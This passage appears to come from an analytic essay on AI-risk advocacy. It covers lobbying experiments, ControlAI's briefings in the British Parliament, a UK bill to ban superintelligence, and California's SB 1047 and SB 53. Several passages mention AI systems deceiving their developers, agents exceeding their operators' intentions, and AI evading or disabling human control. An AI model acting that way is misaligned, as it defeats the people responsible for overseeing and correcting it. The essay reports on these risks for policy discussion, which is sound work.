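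All of this lobbying came late, when the bills were largely finished and most legislators could do little except support or oppose them. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when a bill is being written. Hall and Deardorff's theory would also predict weak results. They argue that lobbying works mainly by giving allies free labour, and these lobbyists approached a random mix of allies, opponents and legislators who didn't care.

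The setting may also matter. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but had no effect when the same conversation took place in the capitol building. The lobbyist may have had more of the staff member's time and attention at dinner than during an office visit.

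### Research briefings for Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on increasing local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor spent 45 minutes presenting studies of letters that remind people to pay their taxes, including one from Peru in which simple reminders had raised payment by 10 percent. The mayors went home with a short written summary.

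Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns. About 32 percent of the towns in the control group were using reminders. The researchers estimate that attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points.

The 10.3-point gain applies only to the 38 percent of invited mayors who attended. Averaged over all invited mayors, the gain is about four points, or roughly 40 extra towns per thousand invitations. An advocacy group estimating the effect of its own invitations should use the smaller figure.

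The session also seems to have informed people who weren't there. Tax officials in the towns of mayors who attended gave more accurate estimates of what the letters achieve, presumably because the mayors told them or passed on the summary. This matters for AI briefings because the person who attends is often an aide who has to explain the subject to someone else.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

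Reminder letters were an easy case. They cost little, offended hardly anyone and brought in money that mayors wanted, and a mayor could order them without asking a legislature. The evidence for them came from randomised trials. Some mayors may also never have heard of the letters, and might have adopted them on a recommendation alone, without seeing any research.

### Donors and access to senior people

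A briefing can only persuade senior officials who attend it. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors can more easily get meetings with senior officials. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices all belonged to members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. The people who wanted to attend had all given money to political campaigns, but the group described them as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

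The member or the chief of staff attended in eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5 percent) and three of the 127 that didn't (2.4 percent). Because these counts are small, the size of the gap is uncertain, though a gap this large would seldom arise by chance. About half of the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, so the word "donors" mainly changed who came.

The emails never said that the visitors had donated to that member, and a member's own donors probably get even better treatment. But Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether meeting senior people changed any decisions. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and it never came to a vote.

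This puts AI safety groups at a disadvantage, because AI companies and their political committees have far more money to give. It also means that two groups can each report 50 congressional meetings when one has met with chiefs of staff and the other with staff who answer the mail.

### Applying these results to AI risk

Who makes contact seems to explain part of the difference between these experiments. Camp and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not help its bill, while calls from constituents may have helped. A legislator can learn something about voters from a constituent's call without trusting the caller's expertise, but has to trust a lobbyist to accept the lobbyist's explanation of a bill. This need for trust is a particular problem for anyone warning about loss of control, because experts disagree about the danger and a legislator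 can't easily check who is right.

Calls from constituents therefore look like the better tool for winning votes on an AI bill, at least in a state legislature. Bergan warns that calls would probably have less effect on well-publicised issues where the parties have taken sides. The bullying bill had little press coverage and no settled party positions, which was roughly true of AI in 2021. By 2026 the parties had moved apart on regulating AI, and 22 phone calls may not move a Republican who already opposes new rules for companies. The agreement between the parties seen in the email experiment may also have faded.

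How easily the official can act matters too. A mayor can simply send the letters. A legislator who becomes convinced that frontier models need mandatory testing has to find cosponsors, get a committee's time and win a vote despite opposition from companies that would have to pay for the tests. The Brazilian result is a better guide to smaller things a legislator can do alone, such as asking a question at a hearing or writing to a regulator.

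None of these experiments measured what happens when a rich opponent lobbies back. Nobody else was lobbying on the veterans' bills, and on student aid dozens of colleges were lobbying for the same thing as the trade association. If a safety group briefs an aide on Monday and a company's lobbyist meets the same aide on Wednesday, the effect of the first meeting might be gone by the end of the week. But an aide who has only ever heard from companies might learn more from one meeting with a critic than from a tenth meeting with a company.

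Even a real effect on individual legislators may not change the result. Suppose a campaign arranges calls to every member of a 100-seat chamber and, as in Michigan, raises support by 12 points. A bill that would have had 45 votes now passes with 57. A bill that would have had 30 still fails, and one that would have had 60 would have passed anyway. The campaign changes the outcome only in the first case, so a group with limited money would benefit from estimating the vote before it starts calling.

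Experiments can also miss some influence because legislators talk to each other and often copy colleagues who know a subject well. If a legislator gets a briefing and repeats it to a friend in the control group, both may support the bill, and the briefing will appear to have had no effect.

AI safety groups could run their own experiments with little extra effort. A group can't brief a whole legislature in its first month, so it could invite legislators in random order and compare those invited early with those still waiting, using a public measure such as questions asked or bills cosponsored. The comparison has to include early invitees who declined, because legislators who accept a briefing differ from those who don't. ControlAI's rate of support among the lawmakers it has briefed doesn't come from such a comparison.

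## Briefing campaigns in Washington and Westminster

Orpheus's meetings in Congress and ControlAI's work in the British Parliament are the two best-documented briefing campaigns on AI risk. Neither campaign picked its contacts at random, so neither can show what would have happened without it. Most of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from the advocates. But anyone can check some of what followed in Britain, because supporters signed a statement, peers spoke in debates and ministers had to answer questions.

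### Two months in Congress

In the spring of 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety on a response to a federal consultation about holding AI developers accountable, Orpheus wondered how policymakers would react to ideas such as licensing frontier models. Few people in AI policy could tell him, because most had never spoken to a congressional aide. He asked 10 to 20 people in the field whether he should go to Washington. Several said yes, most were unsure, and one prominent person told him not to.

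He arrived in May with little policy experience and sent a short email to aides who handled technology. By the end of June he had held 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents. A few aides introduced him to a total of two members of Congress.

Many aides told Orpheus they were desperate to learn about AI but had not had time, though he had half expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies were building frontier models, and then how to regulate AI without losing to China. The timing helped, because ChatGPT had been out for six months and the extinction statement was published in the middle of his trip. He doubts he could have got so many meetings on any other subject.

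In about 10 percent of the offices, an aide said the member was very interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a large part in someone else's. That would be five to seven offices if Orpheus visited each one once. He counted about four aides who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. He thinks finding these people was most of what the trip achieved, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists do best by helping their allies.

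He was less well prepared to help them. Many aides asked for a draft bill that set out his licensing system, which they could have started working on that afternoon, but he had only a consultation response of more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip he began to bring a one-page summary. Orpheus doesn't credit the trip with any legislation. He believes he mostly got aides to think more about AI risk and give it higher priority.

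### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in late 2024. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, most of which she gave with a colleague. She met the parliamentarian in person at 126 of them and only staff at the other 14. Orpheus had mostly met junior aides, so the British campaign had far better access to lawmakers.

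MPs accounted for 42 percent of the briefings, members of the unelected House of Lords for 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 percent. That is about 59 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons, or 9 percent. The true share may be slightly lower, because some of the 14 staff-only meetings were probably with MPs' offices. ControlAI as a whole has briefed over 150 British parliamentarians, along with the prime minister's office. If MPs made up the same share of that total, it has briefed only about 10 percent of them.

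García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of the first 70 parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, having perhaps used ChatGPT to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She based these impressions on conversations and didn't test anyone. The people she met had agreed to spend 45 minutes on AI, so the rest of Parliament may well have known less.

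García Martínez opens a meeting by handing over the 2023 extinction statement and waiting while the parliamentarian reads the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. Then she explains what worries the signatories. If she opened with her own claim that AI could kill everyone, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to prove it on the spot. When people assume that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone, she replies that it only has to work out that its developers' plan is a poor way to reach its goal.

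Others suspect that company heads talk about extinction to impress investors. She answers that some of the scientists who signed have nothing to sell, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out. She also brings press articles and a poll of the public that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

At the end she asks the parliamentarian to support a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a ban. Supporters endorse a claim about security and a call for regulation, but on extinction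 they agree only that other people have given a warning.

### How support spread

One in three of the first 70 parliamentarians had backed the statement by mid-May 2025. The total passed 100 that December. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* that it was over 125 by the end of July 2026.

García Martínez describes the growth in three stages. The first few supporters were the hardest to get, since nobody wanted to be alone on a list about human extinction. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the number rose steadily as she gave more briefings. After that it rose faster because supporters introduced her to colleagues, MPs felt safer joining people they trusted, and more constituents used ControlAI's website to email their MPs.

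Her figures support this account for 2025. One in three of 70 is about 23 supporters, gained in roughly six months. ControlAI then gained nearly 80 more in about seven months, although García Martínez gave only about 70 more introductory briefings over those seven months and the next two. Some people must have signed without a briefing from her, or long after one. Growth then fell below its initial rate, with only about 25 supporters added between December 2025 and the following July. The group may have run out of people who were easy to convince, or turned its attention to legislation.

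Introductions from colleagues probably mattered more than emails from constituents. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation posted on a forum for effective altruists, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced 5 to 10 supporters, or at least a thousand emails per supporter. It is hard to tell whether a particular MP signed because of the emails.

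The same evaluation compared ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote, looking at how fast each recruited, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. It concluded that funding ControlAI's outreach was likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge a recruitment drive, but even low-cost signatures are worth funding only if they eventually affect policy.

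The number of supporters is fairly reliable even though ControlAI reports it, because the group publishes names and anyone listed by mistake could object. The rate of support is harder to interpret. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, puts it at about one in two British lawmakers briefed, up from one in three. The pitch may have improved, or lawmakers may have found it easier to join a list that already had a hundred names. Neither rate includes anyone who ignored García Martínez's emails. Many of the 125 supporters are peers, who don't stand for election, and even if all of them were MPs, they would make up less than a fifth of the Commons.

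### Debates and ministers' answers

The first results in Parliament were debates. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened one on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where MPs debate issues but can't vote on them. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence.

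Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Hunt and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, both began their speeches by thanking ControlAI for its support. This is better evidence than the group's own account, because peers gain little by telling the House that a campaign group helped them. ControlAI probably made Hunt's debate happen sooner or made it better informed. Fairfax's question had a source besides ControlAI. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had already made the subject respectable by warning about autonomous AI systems that might escape human control, and Fairfax built his question around that warning.

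The debates and questions got ministers to state a position, which hardly changed. On 3 December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an MP that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Two weeks later another minister, Baroness Lloyd, repeated the same sentences to a peer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She also listed loss of control among the subjects the AI Security Institute studies. In late January she told Hunt that people were still debating whether superintelligence was achievable. A week later Lord Leong told the Labour peer Baroness Berger that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030.

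Whoever drafted these answers could already explain the risk, so the government learned nothing from the questions. Ministers said even less about legislation. In January Narayan declined to "speculate on legislation" for future sessions. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* describes the same problem in 2025, when a question about when a consultation on frontier AI would begin drew general remarks about regulators.

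The government's settled view was that existing regulators should regulate AI at the point of use. When an MP asked in May 2026 about risks as serious as nuclear weapons, a minister pointed to this regulation and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Regulation at the point of use can stop a bank from relying on a biased lending model, but it does much less about harm caused by a model its developer is still testing, which is closer to what Hunt and Fairfax were asking about.

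### A bill written by campaigners

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask García Martínez what to do about superintelligence, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, García Martínez began to suggest next steps earlier in each meeting. The group also started writing legislation that supporters could use.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP backed by more than ten other MPs, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment defined superintelligence, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes as potentially the first such definition in law. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

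The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI able to cause serious damage to national security because it can get round or disable the human authorities responsible for that security. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition.

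A ban of this kind is difficult because a developer may not know that a system can defeat human authorities until the system exists. The bill therefore also provides for officials to monitor and restrict precursors to such systems. If officials defined precursors broadly, they could restrict ordinary frontier models, but a narrow definition might mean they acted too late.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. Such bills seldom pass, because the government controls most of Parliament's time and usually has the votes to defeat them. Before introducing the bill, Sobel had argued for legislation as a way to make ministers reckon with the threat.

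Three days after his speech, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. But it was considering narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

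The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. No report of a debate or vote that day seems to have appeared, and the bill is not law.

Support fell as the request became more demanding. More than 125 parliamentarians had backed a statement asking for regulation, and a little over 70 signed the letter for a ban. The comparison is rough, because ControlAI had collected names for the statement over nearly two years and the letter was a response to one bill. Signatories such as former ministers were also unusually free to sign what they liked, whereas serving ministers, who decide which bills get time, have to defend government policy or resign.

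The supporters don't all want the same thing either. Berger, who is leading the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". A government could do all of that and still let companies pursue superintelligence. García Martínez's statement has so many names partly because it is broad enough for both Berger and Sobel to sign, but that breadth also makes it a poor guide to how its supporters would vote on a ban.

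ControlAI clearly made a difference to the bill itself, since an MP's small office would have struggled to write new criminal offences and a system for monitoring AI development on its own. This help is the free labour that Hall and Deardorff describe. So far it has produced a bill, a speech and a good deal of press coverage.

### What changed in government policy

By the end of November 2026, Britain still had no law on frontier AI. In September, Lord Goldsmith, one of the former ministers on the letter, asked what the government was doing to get international rules on superintelligence. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September that the United Kingdom was committed to regulating most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Breese reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), that ministers had not agreed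 how far new rules should go or which risks they should cover.

On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had backed ControlAI's statement, was due to lead the first debate in the main Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. He planned to call for binding rules and for Britain to take the lead at the G20, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

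The government's position changed most clearly eleven days later, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans "have to remain in control" of AI and announced four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. And governments should try to get as much public benefit from AI as they can. Burnham called this the start of a conversation and didn't promise a bill.

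He also explained what had changed his mind, according to the transcript in Byrne's (2026) *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The AI Security Institute had just written to him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities might grow faster than people's ability to control it. He said some people at the leading companies had told him that governments needed to intervene. He had talked to other national leaders too. He also mentioned "comment from various quarters", which could include campaigners, but he gave most of the credit to insiders and industry.

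Another explanation is that politicians were reacting to events. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan told MPs about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Ministers would have had to respond to those incidents even if ControlAI had never briefed anyone.

The G20 is the campaigners' best claim to influence. Sobel had argued in July that AI safety should be part of the British presidency, the letter repeated the argument on 11 September, and Burnham announced that month that AI would be at the top of the agenda. But a prime minister about to chair the G20, with the AI Security Institute already in place and Rishi Sunak's summit as a model, could easily have had the idea without them. Burnham's four principles also do not include a ban on superintelligence, which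 is what ControlAI most wants.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same method in other countries. Andrea reports that in the first months of 2026, the total number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100, with one staff member in each country. The group says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where two of its people testified alongside well-known researchers. Hearings give a legislature more information than a signature does. But ControlAI is the only source for what prompted these hearings, and Canadian members may have had their own reasons for holding them.

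In the United States, ControlAI has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, but that phrase doesn't show how many were members. Orpheus's experience suggests it could be very few. The group has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, though House offices already get so many mass messages that an aide might not notice ControlAI's share.

In September, Out-Law cited a TIME report that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders was already worried about AI safety, so even if ControlAI helped with such a bill, it would not be converting an opponent.

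### Plain speech and clumsy newcomers

People who want to reduce the risk of extinction disagree about how bluntly to talk about it. Orpheus contrasts advocates who try to convey what they really think with those who choose points they expect to be well received. He felt the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him from being direct. In his meetings he included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it his main point. He would emphasise it more if he made the trip again.

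Advisers have a sensible reason to be cautious. If one tells a chief of staff that AI may kill everyone and is dismissed as a crank, the office may also ignore the adviser's views on testing or export controls. Orpheus accepts that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely open. But an aide who has heard only about hackers will support rules that address only hackers. Something similar happened to Mark Beall at the House China committee, where some members took his warning about superintelligence as a reason to build it before China did.

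ControlAI's experience is the best evidence for speaking plainly. When the group first showed its statement to MPs and staff, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. García Martínez concludes that advocates should be slow to drop a central message just because a few people dislike it.

The people who advised her were clearly wrong, but that doesn't show that blunt language works better than mild language. ControlAI didn't try a softer statement on half of Parliament, and such a statement might have attracted 200 names. Its method is also somewhat cautious, because García Martínez and the statement both attribute the frightening claim to famous scientists.

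She has another argument for directness that doesn't depend on how many people sign. Parliamentarians talk to each other, so an advocate who gives each party a different story will lose their trust. A cautious advocate could rightly answer that stressing hackers in one meeting and extinction in another is not lying, as long as both dangers are real, but would still need to be comfortable giving either briefing with both audiences in the room.

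Plain speech affects which allies a group can work with. ControlAI won't support policies that leave the risk of extinction untouched, and it gives a moratorium on AI data centres as an example. This makes its position easy to understand, but it rules out an alliance with people who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills. García Martínez is more flexible about details. She advises campaigners to defend the essential parts of a policy without letting a dispute over a minor detail prevent its approval.

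According to Orpheus, some experienced people also worry that socially awkward newcomers with no political sense will weaken the work of others. An aide who has sat through one bad meeting on extinction may turn down the next request from anyone who mentions it. Orpheus thought the fear was reasonable but that people took it too far. It had slowed new work at a time when aides were asking for help. He wanted experienced people to tell beginners about specific mistakes instead of warning them off. His own precautions took little effort. He practised on policymakers he already knew, asked for blunt criticism and started with less important meetings.

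García Martínez followed up "relentlessly" with parliamentarians who had not replied, and reports that nobody was angry and some thanked her. She also says that colleagues with technical backgrounds have turned out to be good at briefing. The blunders she describes are mild, such as a visitor to Parliament being late for his meeting because security guards had found a can of chickpeas in his bag.

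But when policymakers are polite, advocates can miss that a meeting did harm, just as they can miss that it was useless. An MP who found a briefing ridiculous would probably thank the visitors, decline to sign and mention it only to friends. The MP's office would then stop answering emails, and the advocates would assume it was busy. Still, the worst fears look exaggerated, since ControlAI was new to Parliament and recruited more than 100 supporters there without any obvious backlash.

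### Research or advocacy

García Martínez also discusses an argument about how the field spends its money and people. In a 2025 series of posts, the pseudonymous writer Mass_Driver estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. On this view, the main problem is AI developers' bad incentives, which governments can change. But papers on extinction risk won't lead governments to do so unless someone takes the ideas to lawmakers.

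Mass_Driver met many congressional offices that lacked basic information. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Some of those offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee, which deals with such laws. One representative didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works. The director of one district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

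Companies were much better represented. By Mass_Driver's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. This overstates the opposition on AI, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists also work on issues such as tax and deliveries. OpenAI, the only one of the four that mainly sells AI, had 18.

García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources but isn't much interested in the ratio. She relies on research in her briefings and thinks it has to come first, to establish whether there is a problem and what might solve it. She disagrees with researchers who assume that advocates only repeat other people's findings. Parliamentarians have asked her team policy questions that took months to think through.

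In any case, a donor needs to know how much one more advocate would add compared with one more researcher, and a ratio of three to one can't show that. The answer depends on what is holding policy back. Offices that don't know what a data centre is need someone to explain the basics. But many of the aides Orpheus met were already worried about extinction and still had no plans to work on it, and the more interested ones wanted a draft bill. Writing one means deciding which models need a licence, what tests they must pass and who runs the tests. This is research, though much closer to a lawyer's work than to an academic's. ControlAI needed both advocates and researchers to get from its first briefing to Sobel's bill.

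Orpheus's most useful contribution may have been helping to write the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which he did before he left for Washington. He expected little from it, but now thinks this work did more than a hundred times as much good as many other things he has done. ControlAI later relied on the sentence in both its briefings and its campaign statement.

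## State laws that advocacy groups helped to write

ControlAI's help with a bill in Britain has so far led to a speech and a letter, but similar help in the United States has led to legislation. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI since September 2025. Advocacy groups had a large part in California's law, the first of the three. It is much weaker than the bill those groups started with, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

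### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California senate, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version the legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and over $100 million of computing.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable.

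Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That clause comes close to describing loss of control. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

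From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them for breaking the rules. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the first penalty could have reached about $10 million.

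### What the groups and the senator supplied

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that promote it and often help draft it. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Encode Justice (now Encode), which began as a student group. The third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on incomes and corporate power, so the coalition was wider than the AI safety movement.

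The sponsors helped with the text, lobbied for the bill and argued for it in public. Their help was free, like ControlAI's help for Sobel. The bill needed a computing threshold, rules for modified copies of a model and duties for cloud companies. The public record doesn't show who wrote which clause, so it is impossible to say how much of the bill came from the groups.

Advocacy groups also commissioned polls. One for the Center for AI Safety found that 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll and found 28 percent support. Few voters can have known the bill's details, so both results probably depended mostly on how each poll described it.

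The endorsements were harder to dismiss because they came from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. But the sponsors' expertise also left them open to attack. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI models for safety and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his stake in July 2024.

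Wiener supplied two things the groups couldn't, a seat in the legislature and the skill to get a difficult bill through it. He had shown early interest by publishing an outline of an AI safety bill, SB 294, in September 2023. He decided which amendments to accept and took public responsibility for the bill. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, the final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

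### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed SB 1047. Investors said it would hurt start-ups, although hardly any start-up could spend $100 million training one model. Their better argument was that start-ups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download, and the bill might discourage those releases.

Academics made the same point. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would harm open models and university research. A developer that publishes a model can't control what others do with it, and the bill's duty of care extended to many modified copies. By August the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled, which answered part of this objection. The remaining disagreement was about whether a company should publish a model that someone could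 easily turn into a weapon.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Members of Congress seldom intervene in state bills. All eight were Democrats, so Newsom was hearing objections from his own party as well as from companies.

Wiener changed the bill repeatedly. The early version required a developer to make a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that a model did not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The final version required only reasonable care. In August, after Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the largest penalties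 to cases of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other large opponents still opposed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing.

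These reasons don't fully explain the veto. A year later Newsom signed a law that used the same 10²⁶ threshold, had no test for high-risk settings, and put most of its duties on even fewer companies. A size limit arguably does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that can block a release. But the two texts differ more in what companies had to do and what they risked if they failed, and companies had fought those parts hardest.

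### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state develop rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Li led the effort with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because Li was a prominent critic of SB 1047, industry could not easily dismiss the result.

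The group published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. Safety researchers had a chance to influence the report, since Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Center for Governance of AI were among the reviewers of the draft. The final report found growing evidence for risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It did not endorse any particular bill.

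Wiener already had a bill under way. SB 53 began in January 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing centre, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the duties on companies in July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The unanimous vote came before this change, so it is not evidence of support for regulating frontier AI. The Senate passed the amended bill 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

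The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) names the bill's sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. It also reproduces much of a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill, clause by clause, to recommendations in the expert report. The letter was useful because a legislator who worried about defying the governor could see from it that the bill followed the advice of the governor's own experts.

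The sponsors told senators in their letter that the attorney general could use regulations to change which developers the law covered, but by September the bill only let the Department of Technology recommend changes. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The table compares the two bills' main provisions.

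| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ calculations; full duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Survived, but narrower |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol before training, with a duty of reasonable care | Developer publishes and follows its own framework | Survived, but weaker |
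| Release | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Public report on the model first | Ban dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop its models | No requirement | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Survived, usually slower |
| Use inside the company | No separate report | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk to the state | New |
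| Largest penalty | 10 to 30 percent of training cost | $1 million per violation | Much lower |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting serious risks | Similar protection | Survived |
| Oversight | New nine-member board | Existing state agencies | Board dropped |

SB 53 added little to what the leading companies had already promised. Senator Scott Wiener's office said it turned their voluntary commitments into law, and its sponsors wrote in a letter that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing. These descriptions were accurate, though they were partly meant to reassure nervous legislators. The main change was that large companies could now be penalized for breaking their own safety plans or misleading the public about them.

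Even so, the law mentions loss of control, a risk that the 18 state committee reports on AI had left out. According to The New Republic, it refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

### New York's RAISE Act

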